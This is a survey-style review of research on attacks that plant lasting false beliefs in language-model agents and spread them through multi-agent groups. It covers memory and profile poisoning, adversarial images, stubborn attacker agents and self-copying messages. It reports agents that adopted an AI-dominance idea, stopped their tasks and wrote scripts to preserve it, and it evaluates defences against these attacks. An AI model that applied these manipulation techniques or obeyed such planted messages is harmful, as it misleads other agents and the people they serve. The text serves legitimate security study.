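# Attacks that give language-model agents lasting false beliefs through prompts or preference training

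## What it means to attack an agent's beliefs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over several steps, with instructions, a memory, tools or other agents to talk to. An agent's errors often come from gaps or mistakes in what the model learned. But an attacker can also plant a false claim, either by controlling text that the agent reads or by training the model to favour the claim, and can try to make it last.

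*Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreements in teams of programming agents. In one example, an agent has the wrong name, distinct() instead of set(), for the Python function normally used to remove duplicates from a list. Nobody benefits from this mistake. A call to distinct() crashes as soon as someone runs the code, and Python offers other ways to remove duplicates.

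Now take a group of agents from different medical fields that discuss patients, one of which an attacker altered before it joined. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, use such a group to illustrate the danger, and one of their sample falsehoods is that smoking is good for health. The altered agent backs its claim with invented studies and expert opinions. Nothing crashes, and the other agents usually have no means of checking. (Tianjie Ju is the first author of both papers, so the year has to tell them apart.)

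Both agents hold a false belief, and a direct question would reveal it in either one. They seem to differ in that somebody wants the medical agent to be wrong and has arranged for it to argue for its false belief. This distinction is not entirely clean, because the researchers in the 2025 study edited the error into the coder as a stand-in for an honest mistake.

A model can get a claim from its parametric knowledge or from its context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its weights, the numbers set by training, without help from the context. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, including instructions, conversation, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and whatever the surrounding software fetches from storage. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for instance, software looks up stored text that resembles the question and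 adds it to the context before the model answers. An agent's "memory" usually works this way. A falsehood in the context therefore has an effect only as long as something keeps supplying it, whereas one in the weights is present wherever the model is used.

### Belief, and how studies measure it

Here, a belief is what a model tends to assert and act on when people ask about a claim in different ways. The word does not imply consciousness. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar definition, drawn from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things that agree with it, when asked directly. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the whole agent, defining beliefs as commitments that the system stores,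 updates and uses to guide its actions. The paper calls this use "operational rather than philosophical". This definition has the advantage of covering a false note in an agent's memory, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

The most important word here is "consistently". In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted a claim as one of a model's beliefs only if the model gave the same answer to every rewording of the question and also rejected the contrary answer. They used this strict test because language models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests, a tendency called sycophancy, which makes the answer to a single yes-or-no question unreliable. They treat the beliefs that pass the test as a lower bound on what the model believes.

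In practice researchers use several instruments, and these can disagree with one another.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they restrict what a model can express, as *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* notes, and they show the model a false answer it might never have produced. Open questions avoid both problems, but the replies then have to be judged, generally by another language model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had such a judge decide whether each reply fitted the true or the false version, and dropped the ambiguous ones. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, checked their judge against a second model on 200 answers. The two agreed on 87.5% of them, after weighting the sample to match the full set, which is good enough for large effects but not for small ones.

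Rephrased questions test whether an agent gives a false answer only to one wording of a question or to other wordings too. Ju and colleagues (2024) report how often an agent gives the false answer to the original question, how often it does so after a rewording, and how often it still gives the true answer. When they put a bare false answer into the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 37.8% for true answers and 75.7% for false ones on one dataset. These scores add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both. A high score for false answers therefore does not always mean that the agent has stopped giving the true ones.

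Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can compare the probability of the true answer with that of the false one. This detects shifts too small to change the reply. But as with any single question, rewording it can change the probabilities.

Finally, a false premise can affect what the agent does. In *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked agents to calculate an import tariff based on sushi's country of origin, which the user wrongly took to be Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea. Across the 71 tasks with false premises of this kind, MiniMax-M3 did best, handling 68% correctly, while GPT-5.1 handled 41% and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash handled 7%.

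Those agents probably didn't believe that sushi comes from Korea, or at least not all of them did. An agent can go along with a customer's premise and still answer "Japan" if someone asks. An agent can also give a false answer in private without endorsing it in front of others. Huang and colleagues put agents in a group discussion and, after every round, asked each one for its answer in a separate call that the others could not see. With three attackers among ten agents, the unaltered agents gave the attackers' false answer in private after 51.6% of the turns they took once an attacker had spoken. They endorsed it in front of the group in only 19.7% of those turns, so a researcher who read only the conversation would have missed most of the effect.

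Some researchers look for belief inside the model instead. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria for when an internal pattern counts as a belief, including coherence (it respects the logical relations between claims) and uniformity (it works the same way across subject areas). Tests of how deeply a model holds a planted fact, such as those of Slocum and colleagues, combine this kind of internal evidence with questions several steps removed from the fact. Most studies of attacks use simpler tests, and the reliability of a reported "belief" depends on the test used.

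### Knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's parametric knowledge, its context, or what other agents say. Such conflicts can arise without an attacker. The most common kind is between context and parametric knowledge, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, identifies updated information as a frequent cause. In these cases, the world has changed since the model was trained, and the document in its context is correct.

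Models often fail to follow instructions about whether to rely on their own knowledge or on a passage in the context. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer from their own knowledge despite such a passage, GPT-5.2 gave its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, a passage attributing the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos to Mars's gravity counts as plausible, while one attributing them to a dance party counts as implausible. When told to use only the passage, the same model did about 31 points worse with an implausible contradiction than with a passage it agreed with, because its own knowledge still influenced its answers. The experiment is relevant to attacks because it shows how easily text pulls a model away from its own view. That does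 not necessarily mean pulling it away from the truth, since the plausible passages came from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer.

Sources within the context can also contradict each other. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), a survey whose categories many later papers adopt, calls this inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists its causes as noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation. Only the last is an attack, and a model that sees only the text may be unable to tell which cause is present. Agents often encounter the contradiction partway through a task. In one *KC-Bench* setting, a customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that does not, and the agent has to resolve the mismatch before revealing any information.

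The same survey includes a category for inconsistency, where a model's answer changes when the question is reworded. By the strict test above, such a model has no belief about the question.

Agents can also conflict with each other. *Conflicts in Texts* counts inconsistencies across models as knowledge conflicts, and a team built from different models will have them. Ju and colleagues (2025) call these natural differences mild and distinguish them from task-critical conflicts, which concern a fact the task would normally use, like set() for a programmer removing duplicates. They represent knowledge as subject-relation-object triples and argue that a team can outdo a single agent only if its members' sets of triples do not fully overlap. These sets can differ without contradicting each other, since one agent may just know something another does not, and it would be a stretch to call that a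 conflict.

In the discussions that Huang and colleagues ran without an attacker, 0.6% of agents finished on the false answer under study. With one attacker among ten agents, 44.8% of the others did. The researchers had chosen false answers that a model almost never gives unprompted, and they did not count other wrong answers, so the overall error rate without an attacker could be far higher than 0.6%.

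### The phrase "adversarial risk scenarios"

In their coding study, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that a planted error in one coder did little harm to most of their teams, whereas earlier studies had reported severe harm. In section 4.3, they attribute the difference partly to earlier work often taking place "under adversarial risk scenarios". They write that the methods in that work "enforce persistent belief alignment in the manipulated agent", through the attacker's prompt or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. They define neither quoted phrase, but cite Ju and colleagues (2024) and *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) as examples.

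Neither example fits the description very well. In *Agent Smith*, the attacker puts a specially altered image into one agent's memory. The image then spreads to other agents and makes them ask harmful questions and give harmful answers. The agents do not come to accept any false statement of fact, so "belief" is a loose word for what spreads. The 2024 study of manipulated knowledge uses DPO, but only to make the agent persuasive. The falsehood is added in a separate step with ROME, a knowledge-editing method that changes a specific fact the model recalls by altering the weights of one layer.

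ROME is also one of the methods that the 2025 study used to give its coder an "honest" error, so the tool cannot be what makes something an attack. The only criterion left in the sentence is "persistent", meaning that an attacked agent keeps returning to the falsehood, while an agent that is merely mistaken can give it up. Experiments could test this claim, but the two papers it rests on do not settle it.

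### Five questions for every case

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Published attacks on belief differ so much in these respects that comparing their success rates reveals little. Five questions help show how the attacks differ.

1. What can the attacker touch? The attackers in Huang and colleagues' discussions can only post messages. The attacker in Ju and colleagues (2024) has full access to one agent's weights, but cannot touch any prompt because the hosting platform writes them. Li and colleagues list further routes, including forged documents in a retrieval store, instructions hidden in web pages or tool outputs, triggers planted during training, and groups of agents that fake independent agreement.

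2. What does the attacker want believed? It may be a swapped fact, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football, which is one of the test items in the 2024 study. It may be a claim about the agent's own situation. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) the falsehood is that whoever the agent is dealing with is not human. Where the attacker wants a behaviour and no claim is involved, as in *Agent Smith*, the answer is "nothing", and this is worth knowing too.

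3. Where does the falsehood sit? It could be in the weights, the agent's profile, its memory, a document it will look up, or the conversation of the moment. One version of the attack in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* adds a sentence to the profile, the standing description that the agent consults whenever it makes a decision, and a single change is enough to affect later tasks.

4. How long does it last? Persistence means that a false belief survives after the attacker's message is gone, across further questions, new sessions or more training. Many experiments stop short of testing this. The agents of Huang and colleagues see only the last five rounds of talk, and the attackers are still talking in the final round. The result establishes how far the falsehood has spread by then, and leaves open what the agents would answer a day later in a fresh conversation.

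5. Who else does it affect? Agents that store their conversations can carry a falsehood out of the room, and Ju and colleagues (2024) found that some did. In the largest simulation by Gu and colleagues, one image reached nearly all of a million agents within about 30 rounds of paired chats.

Where a falsehood is located largely determines how long it can last. However, an agent may read a false sentence in its profile at every step and still drop the claim as soon as someone argues with it.

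### Direct preference optimisation

The 2025 paper names two routes, prompts and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs more explanation than prompting because its danger lies in what the method omits.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people like. They collect preferences by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices as a numerical reward. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

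The method needs a set of prompts, each with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. It also needs two copies of the language model. Training changes one copy, while the other, the reference model, stays as it was. For any answer, let r be the logarithm of a ratio, namely the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model:

r = log( P_trained(answer | prompt) / P_reference(answer | prompt) )

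If training has made no difference to the answer, r is 0. If the answer has become likelier, r is positive. The loss for one pair, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(β[r_w − r_l])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained one back. (The formula in Ju and colleagues (2024) lacks the minus sign. This must be a slip, because making that quantity small would favour the rejected answers.)

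The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every answer has a hidden reward R and a rater picks w over l with probability σ(R_w − R_l). The second is that the ideal model maximizes reward minus the penalty for straying. Rafailov and colleagues show that this ideal model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = βr plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving β[r_w − r_l]. The loss is thus the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, treated as a predictor of raters, gives to the rater's choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty for straying is implicit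 in the use of the reference model.

At the start of training, the two copies are identical, so r_w and r_l are both 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the model predicts the rater's choices no better than chance, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, and training raises the margin r_w − r_l to 10, then σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313.

A margin of 10 can come from small changes in the probability of each token (a word fragment), because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have 50 tokens each. If every token of the preferred answer becomes 10% more likely, r_w is about 4.8, and if every token of the rejected answer becomes 10% less likely, r_l is about −5.3. The margin between them is then about 10, which means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected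 one have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

Training also pushes hardest on the pairs that the model orders wrongly. The strength of the push is proportional to σ(−β[r_w − r_l]), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10, and 0.73 at a margin of −10. Only the difference between r_w and r_l matters, so a pair with r_w = −2 and r_l = −12 also has a margin of 10, even though its preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. An attacker who uses DPO to make a model frequently state a falsehood may therefore get a model that has mainly stopped stating the truth.

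The preference-training loss depends only on four probabilities and a label for which answer is preferred, not on whether either answer is true. If "smoking is good for health" is labeled as preferred and "smoking is harmful" as rejected, the loss still starts at 0.693 and still reaches 0.313 at a margin of 10. Ordering a pair "wrongly" means only that the model's ordering differs from the label. Training favors accurate answers only if the people who choose the labels care about accuracy and know the answer.

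Rafailov and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its assertions. They wanted preference training partly so that a model could know of a misconception that half of all people share without asserting it in half of its replies. Preference data lets developers, and anyone else who can supply the training pairs, choose which known views a model asserts. The pairs need not contain false answers. In those of Ju and colleagues (2024), the same model wrote both answers, and the preferred one is long and full of evidence while the rejected one is short. The agent learns from these pairs to argue at length for whatever it already believes.

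## An attacker who controls one agent's input in a group

An attacker who cannot train an agent may still be able to change what it reads. In a group, one altered input can affect many agents, because they read each other's messages and often store them. How far the effect spreads depends on why the content gets passed on. The software around the agents may copy it automatically, one agent may keep arguing for it, or the agents may adopt an idea and decide to spread it themselves.

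### Agent Smith

In 2024, Gu and colleagues studied automatic copying by simulating a crowd of agents that chat in pairs about pictures. Each agent runs on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, and has a record of its last three exchanges and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software randomly splits the agents into askers and answerers, then pairs each asker with an answerer for a four-step chat.

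1. The asker writes a short plan describing the picture it wants to talk about.
2. A retrieval program compares the plan with the images in the asker's album and picks the closest match.
3. The asker writes a question about that image and sends both to its partner.
4. The partner answers, and the software saves the image in the partner's album.

The attacker puts one image into one album. The image looks ordinary, but the attacker has altered it so that the retrieval program picks it whatever the plan is. Step 4 then gives the partner a copy, and the next time the partner is an asker, the program picks the image again. The image also produces harmful questions and answers, but its spread does not depend on them. In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading between albums at a high rate even though few of the agents carrying it produced the harmful text.

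The image spreads according to the same kind of equation as an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that an asker with the image passes it to a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in each round. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Carriers lose the image because new pictures push the oldest ones out of a full album.

Among N agents there are N/2 chats in a round. A chat can create a new carrier only if the asker has the image and the answerer does not, which has probability c(1 − c). Hence

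change in c per round = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Treating time as continuous, and writing c₀ for the share at the start, Gu and colleagues obtain

c(t) = c₀(β − 2γ) / [(β − 2γ − c₀β)e^(−(β − 2γ)t/2) + c₀β]

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers approaches 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at first. Otherwise, the infection dies out. The factor of 2 arises because each agent asks in only half of the rounds, so a carrier creates at most β/2 new carriers per round on average. The infection can grow only if this exceeds the rate of loss.

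Suppose 10 of 100 agents carry the image, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Of the 50 chats, about 4.5 pair an asker who has the image with an answerer who lacks it, and 3.6 of these pass it on. One carrier loses it, so the next round starts with 12.6 carriers on average. Starting from a single carrier, the formula gives 16 carriers after ten rounds, 63 after twenty and 74 after thirty, just short of the ceiling of 75. With only one carrier, the infection could also end early by chance, which the formula does not include. If γ is 0.5 instead, the original ten carriers still create 3.6 new ones in the first round, but five lose the image. About three carriers remain after ten rounds, and about one after twenty.

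Early growth is exponential, so making the group larger delays its takeover only slightly. With β = 1 and γ = 0, an infection that starts from one agent needs only about 14 more rounds to take over a billion agents than to take over a million.

In simulations with 256 agents and fairly varied conversations, about 98% of the agents were producing the harmful text by round 24. Cutting the album from ten images to two, which makes carriers lose the image sooner, reduced the share at round 16 from 78% to 54% in one version of the attack but did not stop it. The run with a million agents took about 30 rounds, but to save computing time, the researchers started it with the image already in 1,024 albums. By their own formula, starting with a single album would have added at least 14 rounds.

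These experiments measure harmful behaviour more than belief, since an agent counted as infected only if its output exactly matched a harmful sentence or command that the attacker had chosen. When Gu and colleagues instead tried to persuade agents with written instructions, placed in an agent's chat history or inside a picture, no agent became infected. Lee and Tiwari (2024) later described malicious text prompts that do copy themselves between connected agents.

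### An agent that never changes its answer

Telling one agent to be stubborn takes much less skill. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a randomly chosen wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, presented it as the agent's own belief, and told the agent to keep defending it and to rebut the others. The other agents had ordinary instructions. The group talked for ten rounds, and after each round every agent reported a probability for each option. The attacker could not edit the other agents' instructions or change who talked to whom.

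To explain the results, the researchers borrowed a model of human opinion from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each agent has two settings between 0 and 1. Let k be its attachment to its first opinion, and m the weight it gives its current opinion as opposed to its neighbours'. Then

new belief = k × first belief + (1 − k) × [m × current belief + (1 − m) × neighbours' average]

The average counts a neighbour more if the agent pays it more attention.

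An agent with k = 0.2 and m = 0.5 at first gives the false answer a probability of 0.1. Its only neighbour is the attacker, which always gives that answer a probability of 1. After one round the agent's probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.46. After two it is 0.60, and it eventually settles at 0.70 because the agent stays partly attached to its first opinion. With k = 0 it would eventually approach 1. Abedini and colleagues prove a more general result. If the other agents in a connected group have no attachment to their first opinions, one agent that never changes its opinion will eventually bring them all to that opinion, even if they give it very little weight.

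The shape of the network matters a great deal. In a star, one central agent talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. In a fully connected network everyone talks to everyone. With six agents, the same settings as above and equal attention to all neighbours, the model gives these results:

- If the attacker is at the centre of a star, the others settle at 70% belief in the false answer.
- In a fully connected network, they settle at 36%.
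- If the attacker is at the edge of a star, the centre settles at 29% and the other edge agents at 22%.

These settings are invented, but the attacker's influence on the group follows the same order for any values short of the extremes.

The experiments produced this order too. Abedini and colleagues ran six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 200 questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. They kept the questions that every unaltered agent answered correctly after a discussion without an attacker, and measured what share of these agents switched to a wrong answer when an attacker took part. The average was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star network, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. Any wrong answer counted, so some of these agents may have chosen a different wrong answer from the attacker's.

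Larger groups resist an attacker better, but size helps least when the attacker is at the centre. In the model, if agents give equal weight to all their neighbours, the influence of an attacker at the edge or in a fully connected network shrinks towards zero as the group grows. An attacker at the centre keeps most of its influence because the other agents receive messages only from it. This matters in practice because many agent systems rely on a central agent to assign work and collect results.

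The researchers fitted this simple equation's settings after the conversations, and the agents do not calculate anything with it. The fitted curves explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in reported beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question. With settings fitted only to the discussion up to round seven, the equation still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. That may be a fairly easy test, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds. The equation also treats an attacker the same as an honest agent that is equally stubborn and equally wrong.

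Making the other agents more stubborn generally lowered the attacker's success, and making them more persuasive did so more consistently. But stubborn agents also find it harder to agree, and they may ignore another agent that has spotted a real mistake. The smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, remained vulnerable whatever its instructions, perhaps because it had trouble staying in character.

### Ideas that agents pass on themselves

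A stubborn agent has to keep talking to have an effect. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that agents would adopt and then spread without further help. Their automated search wrote many versions of an idea, tested how well each one spread, and varied the best ones.

Their first setting was a team of six coding agents. One agent had the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over humans. At the end, the software warned the other agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the idea. This is a better sign of belief than a repeated sentence, because the notes are meant to guide the agent's later work. The researchers had also tried questioning the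 agents afterwards, but found the results too noisy.

The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread better. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although the agents had no access to email. Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance stopped working on their tasks, and some wrote scripts to preserve the message. More harmful actions were rare.

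When the first agent could reach only one teammate, which had to pass the idea on, the idea usually spread no further. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the original agent.

The second setting tested whether an idea could survive a long chain of such steps. Two agents meet, exchange messages for ten turns each, and then keep only the files on their own computers. One of these files, SOUL.md, contains an agent's standing instructions, which the software inserts into the prompt every time the agent starts. The newly infected agents then meet fresh ones.

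Some of the messages asked for an action, such as creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency. The first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had stored the message in SOUL.md, but in only 17% if they had stored it in another file, mostly because those agents never mentioned it. At 55%, an infection keeps growing if each carrier meets two or more new agents, since 2 × 0.55 is greater than 1. Agent Smith uses the same reasoning, but here each new copy requires a language model to comply.

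Messages that promoted a belief were harder to preserve. Many changed as successive agents reworded them, and the changes tended to make them more acceptable. One began as a claim that agents' autonomy depended on American technology and ended as a remark that agents depend on the Linux machines they run on. The weakened versions spread just as well, so even a perfect infection rate is little evidence that agents received the falsehood the attacker wanted them to believe. The automated search found that demanding word-for-word copying partly solved this problem.

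Resistance also varied between models in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages that asked for an action, even when they were already in its SOUL.md, and warned its partner instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always resisted, but did so less often when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not always safer. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

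A short warning stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. They then ran their search against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with this warning. None of the more than 150 messages they tested got past the first new agent. Sometimes the protected agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its file.

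The warning works because these messages contain an explicit request to pass them on. It may not help against Abedini and colleagues' stubborn agent, which insists on a wrong answer without asking other agents to copy anything. It also may not help against the attack in *Thought Virus* (2026), which biases one agent towards a concept by putting seemingly unrelated words in its prompt. That bias spread to the rest of a six-agent network, weakening but not disappearing.

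Papadopoulos and colleagues found little sign of ideas spreading by themselves on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched posts up to March 18, 2026. After they removed one large spam campaign, about 700,000 posts remained, of which some 2,000 looked like attempts to start such a spread. In nearly every case, a few accounts had written most of the related posts, and the activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. The only partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which kept some followers slightly longer, though human owners who liked the joke may have been responsible. The researchers also built a small imitation of the site, where the same search failed to produce any message that spread by persuasion alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect.

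### Scoring agents and correcting their messages

If an attack contains no request to spread it, a defender has to work out which agents or claims to distrust. Abedini and colleagues tested trust scores. The system's owner asks the agents some questions with known answers, scores each agent on its accuracy before discussion, and attaches the score to its messages. The other agents have instructions to follow the high scorers. In one version, the owner sets the scores with ten warm-up questions and doesn't change them afterward. In another, the owner skips the warm-up and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third version combines the two.

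The researchers also tried an attacker that knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers those correctly. The table gives the share of agents that the attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the three network positions.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker exploits it | Warm-up and updates, attacker exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
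| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up works well against an ordinary attacker, but it is much worse than no defence against one that exploits it, because the owner has told everyone to believe the attacker. Updating the scores repairs most of the damage, but three of the five models still do worse than with no defence. Updates without a warm-up avoid this weakness, and they helped four of the models against an ordinary attacker. MiniMax-M2.5 got worse, going from 10% to 16%, although the paper's text reports an improvement for every model. All of these schemes need an owner who already knows the answers to some of the questions.

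The alternative is to check the messages themselves. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on 108 realistic tasks. They inserted false arguments into one agent's instructions, its tools, or a database that all the agents shared. Task success fell from 87.47% to 67.70%. Their defence, ARGUS, places a correcting agent on some of the channels between agents, starting with those that carry the most important routes through the network. The correcting agent guesses what the misinformation is meant to achieve and rewrites suspect messages. In the next round it moves to busy channels and to those whose messages resemble its guess. This raised task success under attack by about 10%, recovering at most half of the loss. The paper also measures how closely the final output served the attacker's aim, but it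 gives the reduction as 28.17% in the abstract and 38.24% in the introduction.

ARGUS monitors only some of the channels. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes STAR, a defence that checks every reply. A language model labels each sentence true or false, gives a confidence score, and writes a correction for each sentence it labels false. STAR then adds up the scores for the sentences labelled false in an agent's reply. If the total passes a threshold, STAR adds the corrections to the reply before the other agents see it and excludes the agent from the final vote.

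Luo and colleagues tested STAR against several attackers at once. In the harder version of the attack, the attackers read each other's latest messages and either support an ally's argument or, if it looks weak, try a new one. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, this cooperation reduced the accuracy of groups running on GPT-5 Nano from 53.50% to 39.25%, but had much less effect on the other two models. ARGUS raised the GPT-5 Nano groups' accuracy from 39.25% to 51.50%. G-Safeguard, which looks for suspicious agents and cuts them off, raised it to 70.25%, and STAR raised it to 80.00%.

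On logic puzzles, however, STAR did worse than G-Safeguard, reaching 41.00% against 52.00% with the same model and attack. This may be because an argument about a puzzle can be wrong without containing a false statement of fact, so a sentence-by-sentence check finds little.

STAR's gains require an extra language-model call for every reply in every round, which at least doubles the number of calls if an agent normally makes one per reply. If the checker wrongly excludes an agent from the vote, the group also loses whatever that agent had right.

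The checker can also be mistaken, because it too is a language model and relies on what it learned in training. It may miss a falsehood that it learned itself, or "correct" a true statement about something that has changed since it was trained. Li, Mi and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts the factual knowledge stored in a model's weights. Taken literally, this would include an accurate report of yesterday's election result from the only agent that had looked it up.

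## False beliefs written into an agent's profile and memory

An attacker who relies on messages has to be present when an agent makes its decision or get other agents to repeat the message. Changing the agent's profile or memory avoids this problem, because the software keeps putting that text back into the agent's context, often with no sign of where a sentence came from.

### The Belief Poisoning Attack

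*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, from January 2026, describes an attack on an agent's belief that it is dealing with a person. The paper builds on a classic social psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

The researchers ran a version with 64 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and gave points to two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 7 gives each student 12 points, column 3 gives the first student 16 and the second 8, and column 1 gives them 18 and 6. If the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so a low column number meant favouritism.

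When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice in this table was column 4.17 for students from different groups and about 6.9 for students from the same group. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the difference disappeared. They attribute this to two things the model learned from human writing, a habit of favouring its own group and a norm of treating humans fairly that overrides the habit. The norm applies only if the agent thinks a human is involved, so an attacker who wants an agent to treat people badly only needs to convince it that no people are there. The experiment can't distinguish this norm from a more general caution that the word "human" triggers, but the attack would work either way.

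The attack has two variants. In the first, the attacker adds a short notice to the agent's profile before the agent starts, describing the exercise as a simulation without real people, in which the word "human" is only part of the scenario. In the second, the attacker alters the reflections that the agent writes after each trial. Before the software saves a reflection, the attacker adds a first-person sentence, worded as if the agent had begun to doubt that its partners were real.

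To find effective sentences, the attacker keeps a library of them and gives each one a weight θ. The probability of choosing a sentence is proportional to e^(θ/τ), where the constant τ controls how strongly the choice favours high weights. The attacker tries a sentence out over several trials and then asks the agent how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that at least one of its partners is a real person. The reward is minus this number. The weight then changes as follows:

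new θ = old θ + η × (reward for this sentence − average reward)

where η sets the size of the steps. Suppose four sentences start with weights of 0 and leave the agent with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average reward is −0.5, so with η = 1 the new weights are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. With τ = 1, the attacker's chance of choosing each sentence goes from 25% to 18%, 22%, 27% and 33%. The attacker also gets the model to rewrite the least effective sentence, and repeats the process. During the actual attack the library and weights stay fixed.

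The researchers used three kinds of table, in which a point for the agent's own group costs the other group two points, one point or half a point. These are the average columns for students from different groups:

| Setting | Costs two points | Costs one point | Costs half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other group described as agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group described as human, no attack | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
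| Profile attack | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Memory attack | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Both attacks | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Both attacks, with defence | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

For students from the same group, the averages stayed between about 6.5 and 7.4. The profile attack had a small effect, and the memory attack had a large one unless favouritism took many points from the other group. In the one-point table, the memory attack moved the average from an even split to roughly 16 points for a fellow agent and 8 for a human.

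The profile attack's effect also faded over the trials, perhaps because the task kept describing the other group as human. The memory attack's effect lasted. But this isn't a fair comparison of persistence, because the attacker wrote to the profile once but added a new sentence to memory after every trial. Neither result shows how long the belief would last if the attacker stopped.

The belief was also true in the experiment, since neither group contained humans. It would be false for an agent that serves real customers, and such an agent might have much better evidence that those customers exist. The profile notice also tells the agent to treat every partner as simulated, so some of its effect may come from obedience rather than belief. Optimising the sentences matters less than the researchers suggest, because sentences drawn at random from the initial library produced a gap between same-group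 and different-group choices about three quarters as large as the optimised ones did.

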